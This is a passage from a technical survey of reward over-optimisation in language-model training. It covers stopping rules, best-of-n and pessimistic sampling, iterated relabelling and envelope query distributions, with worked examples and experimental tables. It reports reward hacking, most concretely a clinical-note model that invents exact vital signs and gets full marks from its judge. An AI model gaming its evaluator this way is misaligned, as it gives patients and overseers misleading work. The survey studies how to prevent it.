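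The estimate of 1.5 depends on the reward model used as the standard. Random noise in that model's scores looks like an error shared by all the judges, so it makes them seem less independent than they are. If the model shares an error with the judges, that error doesn't show up, and they seem more independent than they are. Choosing a different reward model can also change the result. In another test, two reward models from different families ranked answers to open-ended prompts so differently that their rankings had a correlation of −0.21.

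A further audit avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. Five judges chose from 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. The best single judge, selected on separate problems, picked a correct answer 7.5% of the time, while averaging all five judges' scores did so 10.0% of the time. Taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty for disagreement each achieved 10.8%, only one more correct answer than averaging, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the audit is weak evidence of how pessimistic ensembles would perform with a stronger model.

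## How far to optimise before stopping

Over-optimisation eventually lowers true performance, so developers have to decide when to stop. A strict limit on how far a policy can move from the evaluator's training data keeps the gap between score and true performance small, but it also rules out better policies. Several stopping rules work without access to the true objective during optimisation, but each depends on a quantity that developers rarely know. Many developers therefore choose how far to optimise by checking finished policies against true labels. These checks can show that a policy is good, but they can't guarantee it in advance.

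### Why true performance peaks at a middle setting

In the example with ordinary, good and flawed answers, suppose no answer may become more than $m$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. The gap between score and true performance is then at most $m$ times the evaluator's average error on known data, or $0.01m$. The table compares the best policy within each limit with the highest-scoring policy.

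| Limit $m$ | Best true performance within the limit | Bound on the gap | True performance of the highest-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.01 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.02 | 0.664 |
| 3.3 | 0.790 | 0.03 | 0.773 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.08 | 0.736 |
| 16 | 0.800 | 0.16 | 0.672 |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0 |

Loosening the limit on distance from the training data improves true performance up to about 3.3, because the optimiser replaces ordinary answers with good ones. Beyond that, no ordinary answers are left, and the optimiser can raise the score only by replacing good answers with flawed ones, so true performance falls. Mou and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they varied the weight on imitation in AIGB-Pearl.

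The bound suggests a stopping rule. True performance is at least $L-0.01m$, so loosening the limit improves this guarantee as long as the score rises by more than 0.01 per unit of $m$. Here the score rises by 0.092 per unit up to the peak and by 0.002 after it, so the rule correctly stops optimisation at the peak. Any estimate of the average error between 0.002 and 0.092 would give the same result. But a small test can easily miss the flawed answers, and if the estimated error were zero, the rule would never stop optimisation.

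### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar rule for tasks with many steps. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action $a$ in each situation $s$, with later steps counting for less:

$$\eta_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

A reward function can be written as a list of numbers $R(s,a)$. A policy's total reward is then the sum of $\eta_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, which is linear in $\eta_\pi$. The points $\eta_\pi$ for all policies fill a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.

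An optimiser that starts inside the polytope and follows the steepest increase in proxy reward first moves in a straight line. This also raises true performance if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this new direction may reduce true performance. Each further turn makes the path less aligned with the proxy, so the risk of losing true performance grows.

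Suppose the developers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, and the next step makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward could then be as large as $\phi+\theta$. True performance can fall once this exceeds 90°, which happens when $\cos\phi<\sin\theta$. The proxy score $L$ rises by $\|R_1\|\cos\phi$ per unit of distance, where $\|R_1\|$ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that is the same for all policies. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

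$$\frac{L(\pi_{i+1})-L(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta_{\pi_i}\|}<\sin\theta\;\|R_1\|.$$

For a maximum angle of 10°, the optimiser can continue until the score's rate of increase falls to 17% of its greatest possible value. For 30° it must stop at 50%, and for 60° at 87%. If the rate of improvement only falls along the path, as in steepest ascent, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true performance of any on the path.

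Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, including grid worlds and randomly generated environments. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Given the correct angle, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. Smaller angles led to smaller losses.

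The rule loses so much because it guards against a fall in any possible true reward within the angle, and most of those rewards would still be rising when it stops. Karwowski and colleagues also show that, for reward vectors of length 1, the stopped policy's regret against the best policy is at most the polytope's diameter minus $\cos\theta$ times the distance travelled. If the optimiser has travelled half the diameter and the angle is 30°, the bound still allows a regret of up to 57% of the diameter.

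Overestimating $\theta$ makes the rule stop too early, and underestimating it can do as much harm as having no rule. The rule also requires $\eta_\pi$. Developers of large systems can estimate it from samples, but this takes considerable resources and the estimates are noisy. Even in the small tasks, the team had to approximate steepest ascent, because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of situations.

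### Does a small angle describe real failures?

The team introduced the work in a 2023 forum post with the same title, and a reader objected that it misses the central problem. The reader argued that optimising a proxy does little harm if the proxy is approximately right everywhere. Serious failures are failures of generalisation, in which a proxy that works in familiar conditions becomes completely wrong in new ones. In a well-known story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead snakes, and the number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of progress until people began farming snakes for the bounty. On this view, a theorem that assumes a small angle excludes the serious failures.

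The best reply is that the angle already accounts for generalisation, because it weights every combination of situation and action equally, however rare. By this measure, a bounty that also rewards snake farming is far from the true objective even if nobody has farmed a snake yet. The theorem is then correct, but developers can't show that its premise holds by testing the proxy on familiar behaviour.

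In the three-answer example, weighting each kind of answer by how often the starting model gives it produces a correlation of 0.77 between score and true value, which corresponds to an angle of 40°. Weighting all three kinds equally, as the theorem requires, produces an angle of 122°. A developer who used the 40° figure would have no guarantee. At 122°, no step is guaranteed to help, so the rule would forbid any optimisation, even though best-of-8 raises true performance from 0.582 to 0.721. The objection therefore undermines the rule as a practical safeguard, but not the explanation of why true performance starts to fall.

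### Choosing the number of samples

Best-of-n has only one setting, the number of samples $n$. When only the rival's average coverage $C$ is known, the regret bound that Huang and colleagues prove is, for scores between 0 and 1, roughly

$$\frac Cn+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls as the search widens, and the second grows with over-optimisation. The sum is smallest at $n=(2C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. For a root mean squared error of $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a coverage of 10, that is about 160 samples and the bound is 0.19. For a coverage of 100, the best number is about 740 and the bound is 0.41.

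Coverage depends on the prompt. A starting model may often produce an excellent answer to an easy question but hardly ever to a hard one, so the best $n$ differs between them. Huang and colleagues note that developers may have no way to know where over-optimisation begins for a given prompt. Because $n$ controls both the search and the limit on movement away from the starting model, developers also can't search more widely without allowing more movement.

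### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the two. It applies the chi-squared penalty described earlier without training the model. The policy that maximises $L(\pi)-C(\pi)/\beta$ is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y),\qquad w(y)=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac\beta2\big(\hat r(y)-\lambda\big)\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs that score below $\lambda$ drop out, and the others become more likely in proportion to how far they score above it.

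The algorithm first draws $n$ outputs from the starting model and finds the $\lambda$ for which their weights average 1. It then uses rejection sampling to draw from the new policy. Let $M=\frac\beta2(R_{\max}-\lambda)$ be the largest possible weight. The algorithm goes through outputs one at a time, accepts each with probability $w(y)/M$, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the starting model. Somewhat more than $M$ draws are usually enough. With a KL penalty, the number of draws needed for rejection sampling would grow exponentially with $\beta$.

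Once $n$ exceeds roughly $\beta R_{\max}$ times a logarithmic factor, the regret bound derived earlier for the chi-squared penalty holds up to a constant factor. That bound doesn't depend on $n$, so extra samples can't worsen it. True performance may still fall as $n$ grows if it started above the guaranteed level. The best $\beta$ again depends on the rival's coverage and the evaluator's error.

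In the three-answer example, the chi-squared calculation from earlier gives $\beta\approx37$ for a rival that always gives good answers. With that value and enough samples, true performance settles at 0.745. A $\beta$ of 200, more than five times too large, gives 0.619, still better than the starting model's 0.582. Best-of-n falls to 0.293 at 100 samples and approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school and competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with single answers from the starting model, Phi-3-Mini. It lists the reward models in order of size.

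| Reward model | Inference-time pessimism, best $\beta$ | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +12.4 | +13.1 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model. Across all three sets of questions, its average was higher than best-of-n's in eight of twelve comparisons, but most differences were within the margin of error. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, because the team reported its results at the best $\beta$ but kept $n$ fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues point out that answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

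### Win rate and the top fraction

Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, later took a more favourable view of best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) observe that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ mostly outperformed pessimism in the earlier experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. They argue that average true reward is often the wrong target because people only compare outputs in pairs. They measure a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output is truly better than one from the starting model.

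They also measure the evaluator's error in pairs. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ be how often the evaluator and the true objective disagree about which of two outputs from the starting model is better, with ties counting half. The loss in win rate against a rival is then at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac1{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*),\qquad \mathcal E_M(\pi^*)=\sum_y\max\{0,\ \pi^*(y)-M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\},$$

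with $M=n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$. The second term is the part of the rival's probability that the policy can't match without making some output more than $M$ times as likely as before. No method can do better in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor, so for win rate a well-chosen $n$ is enough.

Too large an $n$ still causes over-optimisation. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing $n$ outputs and returning a random one from the top $n/M$, for example from the best 100 when $n=800$ and $M=8$. As $n$ grows, this method approaches Taylor's quantilizer with $q=1/M$. The bound is a constant times $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*)+1/n$, so increasing $n$ with $M$ fixed only lowers it. Developers still have to choose $M$, which now limits how far the policy moves.

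Win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing output is. A policy that gives a slightly better answer 95% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time wins about 95% of its comparisons. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not, in general, guarantee a small regret in average true reward. Their win-rate result supports best-of-n when all mistakes are about equally serious, but offers little reassurance when a few could be disastrous.

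### When softening the choice helps

Soft best-of-n has two settings, the number of samples $n$ and the sharpness $\beta$ with which it favours high scores. Its regret bound uses an error measure that depends on $\beta$:

$$\varepsilon_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta(r^*-\hat r)^2}\big].$$

This is close to the mean squared error when $\beta$ is small and approaches the largest squared error, $\varepsilon_\infty$, as $\beta$ grows. Let $\hat C$ be one divided by the starting model's probability of giving one of the evaluator's top-scoring outputs, and $C^*$ the same for the truly best outputs. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, Aminian and colleagues prove that the regret against the best possible policy is at most

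$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}\big)+2R_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{\hat C-1}n\Big)}+\frac{\log C^*}\beta.$$

The first term is the cost of the evaluator's errors, the second the cost of a limited number of samples, and the third the cost of not always choosing the top score. In plain best-of-n, the third term disappears and $\varepsilon_\infty$ replaces $\varepsilon_\beta$ in the first. For a given $\beta$, softening therefore gives the smaller bound when

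$$\frac{\log C^*}{\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C^*}}\le\beta\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty}-\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\big).$$

This favours softening when the largest error is much worse than the typical one and the starting model gives excellent outputs fairly often. If the evaluator makes no errors, the right-hand side is zero, and softening has no advantage.

A smaller upper bound does not prove that the regret is smaller. In the three-answer example with unlimited samples, the bound is 11.9 for best-of-n and about 2.7 for soft best-of-n at $\beta=2$. Both exceed 1, the largest regret possible on a scale from 0 to 1, so neither is useful as a limit, though they rank the methods correctly. With unlimited samples, soft best-of-n becomes the ideal KL-penalised policy, whose true performance peaks at 0.66, while the true performance of plain best-of-n falls to zero. But plain best-of-8 reaches 0.721,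 so softening helps here only if $n$ is much too large.

The bound from Huang and colleagues grows with $n$ and the bound for plain best-of-n does not, but the two results are compatible because the first uses the average error and the second uses the largest error on any output.

Aminian and colleagues tested plain and softened best-of-n with a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and a language model scored how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large $n$, and softening reduced the decline. The differences were small, with scores staying between about 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, scores rose to around 0.8, a far larger improvement than softening gave.

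### Choosing the setting with true labels

All of these methods leave developers with a number to choose, whether it is $n$, $\beta$, $M$ or $\theta$. A common solution is to produce policies at several settings, obtain true labels for a sample of each policy's outputs, and keep the best. For true values between 0 and 1, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) shows how reliable this is. With $k$ settings and $N$ labelled outputs for each, all the estimates of true performance are within

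$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the correct values with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten settings with 1,000 labels each, the margin is 0.055 at 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't use coverage, smoothness or the evaluator's error, so it is often far more informative than the bounds on the gap. The labels have to come from the optimised policies. Labels on the starting model's outputs can estimate the evaluator's error there, but they don't directly show where true performance peaks.

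Developers can't say whether a setting is safe until the labels arrive, and someone has to run the over-optimised policies to get those labels. That does little harm when the outputs are draft summaries that nobody will use. But when the only true test is to spend advertisers' money or treat patients, the search for a safe setting could itself waste the money or harm the patients it was meant to protect.

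The result also applies only to the policies and prompts that the developers tested. The best setting may change if they train for longer, replace the evaluator or serve a different group of users. The margin concerns average performance, so it can miss rare failures. If 1,000 labelled outputs contain no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 dangerous outputs per million.

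## Widening the trusted region with new labels

Developers can move the trusted region by labelling the optimised policy's outputs and retraining the evaluator on them. The bounds then apply around the new policy, where optimisation can continue. Repeated rounds can produce a large improvement, but a guarantee for each round does not keep the final policy close to the first model. Labels are expensive, so the gain depends on which outputs people label.

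### Relabelling between rounds

Dandapanthula and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as the usual defence against over-optimisation. In each round, developers train a policy against a reward model, collect new human comparisons of the policy's outputs, and retrain the reward model. At an hour per comparison, as in *GDPval*, five rounds of 1,000 comparisons would take two and a half working years of expert time.

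In the example with ordinary, good and flawed answers, a sample of 100 answers from the starting model has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones. After best-of-8 sampling, 7.7% of answers are flawed, so the chance that a sample of 100 contains none falls to 0.03%. If the new labels correct the evaluator's score for flawed answers from 1 to 0, a second round of best-of-8, drawing from the first round's policy, raises true performance from 0.721 to 0.800. With the old evaluator, the second round would have lowered it to 0.42.

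### What the rounds guarantee together

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of round $t$, $L_t$ the average score from that round's evaluator, and $\varepsilon_t$ the evaluator's root mean squared error on the outputs of $\pi_t$. If the average coverage of $\pi_{t+1}$ relative to $\pi_t$ is at most $c$, the earlier bounds give

$$J(\pi_{t+1})-J(\pi_t)\ge L_t(\pi_{t+1})-L_t(\pi_t)-(1+\sqrt c)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

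True performance $J$ is defined the same way in every round, so these guaranteed improvements add up to an improvement over the first model. With $\varepsilon_t=0.05$ and $c=2$, a round's score must rise by more than 0.12 to guarantee any improvement. If each round's guarantee holds with 99% confidence, the guarantees for ten rounds all hold with at least 90% confidence.

Changes in an output's probability multiply across rounds. If no output becomes more than eight times as likely in any one round, an output could still be 32,768 times as likely after five rounds as it was under the first model. A harmful output that the first model gave once in a million times could then make up 3% of the final policy's outputs, even if average performance improved in every round.

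The regret guarantee also changes meaning, because it depends on how well the current model covers the policy it is compared against. If an early round nearly eliminates an excellent answer, later rounds can satisfy their own bounds without ever making that answer likely again.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues ask how to get the most from a single round of labels. Developers choose a query distribution $\nu$, label outputs drawn from it, use the labels to revise the judge's score from $\hat r$ to $\tilde r$, and then train the starting model on $\tilde r$. For any score $f$, let $\pi_f$ be the ideal policy that training on $f$ with a KL penalty would produce. Their bound for training with a KL penalty, which counts the penalty as part of performance, then limits the regret against $\pi_{r^*}$ to

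$$\frac\beta2\left(\max_{0\le t\le1}\max_y\frac{\pi_{f_t}(y)}{\nu(y)}\right)\text{Var}_\nu(r^*-\tilde r),\qquad f_t=(1-t)\,\tilde r+t\,r^*.$$

The proof starts from the fact that this regret equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\tilde r}\,\|\,\pi_{r^*})/\beta$. Following the path of scores from $\tilde r$ to $r^*$ gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\tilde r}\,\|\,\pi_{r^*})=\beta^2\int_0^1(1-t)\,\text{Var}_{\pi_{f_t}}(r^*-\tilde r)\,dt.$$

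A change of measure bounds each variance by the coverage factor times the variance under $\nu$, and integrating $1-t$ gives the factor of one half.

Nobody knows $r^*$, so the team takes a family $\mathcal F$ of plausible scores and looks for the $\nu$ with the smallest worst-case coverage. Let $\bar\pi(y)$ be the highest probability that any $\pi_f$ with $f$ in $\mathcal F$ gives to $y$. The worst-case coverage is the largest value of $\bar\pi(y)/\nu(y)$. The average of this ratio under $\nu$ is $Z=\sum_y\bar\pi(y)$, so its largest value is at least $Z$. The envelope distribution, $\nu^*=\bar\pi/Z$, makes the ratio equal to $Z$ everywhere, so no distribution does better.

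In the example with one kind of bad output, suppose $\beta=8$ and the family contains the judge's score, the true objective and everything between them. Across this family, the share of the policy's outputs that are bad ranges from almost zero to 97%, and the envelope gives bad outputs about half of the labels.

| Source of the labelled outputs | Share of bad outputs | Worst-case coverage |
|---|---|---|
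| Starting model | 1% | 97 |
| Model optimised against the judge | 97% | 31 |
| Envelope | 49% | 2.0 |

The variance in the regret bound also depends on $\nu$, but Dandapanthula and colleagues replace the variance with its largest possible value before minimising. The envelope therefore minimises an upper bound on the regret, so another distribution may give lower regret in practice.

### Sampling from the envelope

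To make the envelope computable, the team assumes that $r^*$ and $\tilde r$ both lie in a ball around the judge. The ball contains every score $\hat r+u$ for which the variance of $u$ on the outputs of $\pi_{\hat r}$ is at most $M^2$ and the values of $u$ differ by at most $S$. For an output with probability $s$ under $\pi_{\hat r}$, the worst score in the ball raises that output alone. This gives $\bar\pi(y)=s\,w(s)$, where

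$$w(s)=\frac1{s+(1-s)e^{-\beta\sigma(s)}},\qquad\sigma(s)=\min\left\{\frac M{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\,S\right\}.$$

The weight $w$ falls as $s$ rises, so the envelope moves probability from the outputs that the judge-optimised model favours to those it rarely produces.

Developers can sample from the envelope by rejection. They train a model on the original judge, draw outputs from it, and accept each with probability $e^{-\beta S}w(s)$, computing $s$ from the model's token probabilities. When $\sigma(s)=S$, as it does for rare outputs, the acceptance probability is $1/(1-s+se^{\beta S})$. They therefore accept nearly all outputs much rarer than $e^{-\beta S}$ and few of the much more common ones. Rejection can be slow, and in one simulation with only five possible outputs it would have needed about 240,000 draws per accepted sample.

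The alternative is to add a bonus of $\frac1\beta\log w(s)$ to the judge's score and train the starting model on the sum. The ideal solution to this training problem is exactly the envelope distribution. Dandapanthula and colleagues recovered it this way in problems small enough to list every output, but have not shown that the method works for language models writing free text.

### How many labels rare errors need

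Suppose there are $K$ bad outputs with a combined starting probability of $\varepsilon$, one good output, and a judge that overrates all the bad ones. Each label corrects the score of that output and no other. If the optimisation pressure is high enough, the envelope gives every bad output a probability of at least $1/(2(K+1))$. After $n$ draws, the chance that any bad output is still unlabelled is at most $Ke^{-n/(2(K+1))}$, so

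$$n\ge2(K+1)\log\frac K\delta$$

labels correct the judge completely with probability at least $1-\delta$. The starting model gives each bad output a probability of only $\varepsilon/K$, so its labels fail until their number is of order $(K/\varepsilon)\log K$. No query distribution can succeed with fewer than order $K\log K$.

With $K=100$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,540 envelope labels are enough. After 7,000 labels from the starting model, there is at least a 95% chance that 12 or more bad outputs remain unlabelled. If the judge scores them 1 and the good output 0, those 12 alone would make up 78% of the trained policy's outputs at $\beta=8$.

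The theorem assumes a single good output. When there are more, it underestimates the number of labels needed, because the envelope doesn't separate harmless rare outputs from harmful ones. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts, removing over 90% of the regret took 16 labels with five outputs in total, 32 with nine, and 64 with seventeen. The theorem can also overestimate the number, because it assumes that each label corrects only one output. For example, a person who sees one invented blood pressure can write a rule against all of them.

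### Clinical notes and trivia questions

The clinical-note experiment described earlier tested this kind of general correction. Qwen3-4B was the writer, Qwen3-8B was the judge, and GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the reference scores in place of physicians. GPT-5.6 Sol used eight notes, either ordinary ones or envelope samples, to revise the rubric. The team tested each trained writer on 16 other medical visits and repeated the process three times.

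| Training updates | Quality, ordinary notes labelled | Quality, envelope notes labelled | Three or more invented vital signs, ordinary | Three or more invented vital signs, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

At 128 updates, the difference in quality was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Envelope labels prevented the damage, but the trained model was hardly better than the untrained one.

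One labelled envelope note came from a visit in which the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note gave exact figures for blood pressure, heart rate and three other measurements, and the original judge gave it full marks. Rubrics revised after envelope notes gave the lowest score for any invented figure. Those revised after ordinary notes only capped or reduced the score for unsupported claims, which was not enough to stop the writer from inventing more.

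The trivia experiment isolates the effect of the query distribution, because each question has only two possible answers and the team could calculate the trained policy exactly. The test had 58 questions, giving 116 answers to label. At $\beta=4$, labelling 256 draws from the starting model, many of them repeats, lowered the trained policy's share of wrong answers only from 37.7% to 33.5%. With 256 envelope draws, the share fell to 2.1%, below the starting model's 3.1%. Covering all 116 answers took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 draws from the starting model. Developers could label every answer in a problem this small, so the results are useful mainly as a test of the theorem.

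Labelling outputs of the judge-optimised model, as a round of iterated RLHF does, worked nearly as well as the envelope. In the trivia test, 4.8% of answers were still wrong after 256 draws. In the clinical test at 64 updates, it did slightly better than the envelope, with a quality of 0.680 against 0.666 and fewer unsupported claims. The two methods had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common. The envelope was clearly better in the simulations with unequal errors, where the judge-optimised model concentrated on the most overrated output, so labelling its outputs corrected the judge only on that one. The envelope should also help when the judge underrates good outputs, since a model trained on that judge stops producing them.

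### The ball around the judge

Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically can't verify the assumption that the truth lies within a known distance of the judge. They defend the assumption because it leads to simple algorithms that worked in their experiments.

A large enough ball makes the assumption true but loosens the bound. In the clinical experiment, all scores lay between 0 and 1, so no two scoring rules could differ by more than the chosen radii of $M=1$ and $S\ge2$ allowed, and the true rule was certain to be in the ball. However, an acceptance rate of 80% implies $Z=0.8\,e^{\beta S}$, which is at least 390 million for the experiment's $\beta=10$. The regret bound then multiplies the remaining error variance by about two billion or more, which makes it too loose to be useful. A smaller ball would give a smaller multiplier, but developers would have to know that the judge's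 errors fit inside it. The trivia experiment avoids this problem because $Z$ can't exceed two, the number of possible outputs.

### Labels for existing records

In offline reinforcement learning, developers may have many recordings of behaviour but only enough money to rate a few of them. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, show that the regret of a pessimistic policy is then at most

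$$\Gamma+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\sigma^2]},$$

where $\Gamma$ depends only on the recordings, $\alpha$ sets the width of the error bars, and $\sigma$ is the evaluator's uncertainty. The average runs over the situations that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits. New labels can reduce only the second term.

Labelling whatever is most uncertain can therefore waste effort. Suppose one kind of situation has 100 labels and another has four, so that $\sigma^2$ is about 1/101 for the first and 1/5 for the second. If the best policy spends 0.1% of its time in the second, adding a label to the first reduces the average uncertainty more than adding one to the second, even though $\sigma^2$ is already about twenty times smaller for the first.

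Developers don't know which situations the best policy would visit. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, estimates this from the current policy. It labels uncertain situations from which that policy can reach others that the evaluator rates highly. With few labels, it performed nearly as well as full labelling. The ratings can be misleading early on, because they come from the same evaluator that the labels are meant to improve.

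### How training can lose good outputs

More labels do not help if the model being trained no longer produces the outputs worth labelling. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this can happen even when the score is exactly the true reward. They measure a model's coverage of the best outputs by the average number of samples needed to see one. For a single prompt, this number equals the model's coverage of a comparison model that gives only the best outputs, each in proportion to its probability under the original model.

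The analysis covers REINFORCE, the basic training method behind PPO and GRPO. Suppose each answer has an adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Each step raises the number in proportion to the answer's current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. If two answers have the same above-average reward, the more common one therefore gains faster.

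In one of their examples, the best answer is worth 1 and starts with a probability of 6%, the second-best is worth 0.8 and starts at 33%, and a hundred worthless answers share the rest. The first step raises the second-best answer's logit nearly four times as much as the best answer's. The second-best answer soon dominates and the best one becomes rarer, even though the average reward is rising. Progress then stalls because the best answer is too rare to affect each step much. REINFORCE took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99.

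The ideal KL-penalised policy never has this problem, since it multiplies the best outputs by the largest factor. The loss occurs on the path that training takes. A penalty for leaving the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-perfect performance has little effect until the best answer is already very rare.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for any small shortfall $\epsilon$ from the best reward, there is a case in which the best answer starts with a probability of one in six but training must pass through policies with coverage of order $e^{1/(4\sqrt\epsilon)}$. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause this. At the largest step size it allows, the theorem guarantees a delay of 57 billion steps for $\epsilon=0.0001$ but only one step for $\epsilon=0.01$, so it doesn't by itself show that ordinary training runs are affected.

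If developers collect labels and start a new round from a policy that now rarely gives the best answers, the regret bound for that round gets worse. For example, if the best answer's probability has fallen from one in six to one in 6,000, the factor $\sqrt C$ that multiplies the evaluator's error in the bound rises from 2.4 to 77.

### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to use a strong KL penalty and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. Each round then makes a small improvement that is easy to compute. In the same example, resetting every ten steps reached a reward of 0.99 in 520 steps. If every round is solved exactly at pressure $\beta$, the policy after $T$ rounds is

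$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{T\beta r^*(y)},\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_T)\le\frac{\log C}{\beta T},$$

where $C$ is the first model's coverage of the best outputs. These outputs never become rarer along the way.

Small errors in each round can still add up. Let $p_t$ be the probability of the best outputs after round $t$, and $\kappa_t$ the KL divergence from the policy that training produced in that round to the round's exact solution. Then, for each prompt,

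$$\sqrt{p_T}\ge\sqrt{p_0}-\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{\kappa_t}.$$

If the best outputs start with a probability of one in six, each $\kappa_t$ must be at most 0.00014 for them to keep at least half of it through ten equally accurate rounds. For a hundred rounds, the limit is a hundred times smaller. When the average error is small enough, the full theorem guarantees that the best outputs keep half their starting probability on most prompts, or about 72% of them for ten rounds.

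Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, which may be too few to reach such accuracy. They prove that a moderate number of steps is enough for several complete algorithms, but their proofs cover only simplified policies that adjust weights on fixed features.

With a learned evaluator, the formula for $\pi_T$ contains $\hat r$ instead of $r^*$, and $T$ rounds at pressure $\beta$ give the same result as one round at pressure $T\beta$. In the example that starts with 1% bad outputs, one round at $\beta=2$ raises their share to 7%, but four rounds with resets raise it to 97%. Each round's policy stays within a KL divergence of 0.42 from its own reference, but the final policy's KL divergence from the first model is 4.3. Resetting the reference without new labels therefore removes the limit on over-optimisation. The training procedure for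 DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, resets the reference when it retrains the reward model, so each new reference comes with an updated evaluator.

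## Which parts of a bound can be certified

A bound guarantees something only if developers can establish every number that goes into it, and each round of labels changes those numbers. Developers can certify the evaluator's average error on reference outputs by labelling some of them, and they can certify a limit on how far a policy has moved by imposing a hard cap on probability ratios. Certified Lipschitz constants for capable language models are so large that the resulting bounds exclude no possible gap between score and true performance. A sample from the reference distribution cannot reveal errors on outputs missing from the sample.

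### Error on known data

Suppose people label $N$ fresh outputs from the reference distribution, and the evaluator's squared errors lie between 0 and 1. If developers fixed the evaluator before they saw the labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon^2\le\hat\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error on the sample. At 95% confidence, 1,000 labels give a margin of 0.039. A margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000 labels, or seven and a half working years at an hour per label.

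A sharper inequality uses the fact that errors can't vary much when their average is near zero. With it, a measured error of 0.01 on 1,000 outputs limits the true error to 0.020 instead of 0.049. If the evaluator made no mistakes on those outputs, the limit is 0.003. The bound on the gap is the square root of the product of this limit and the policy's average coverage. With a coverage of 10, an evaluator with no observed mistakes could still have a gap of 0.17.

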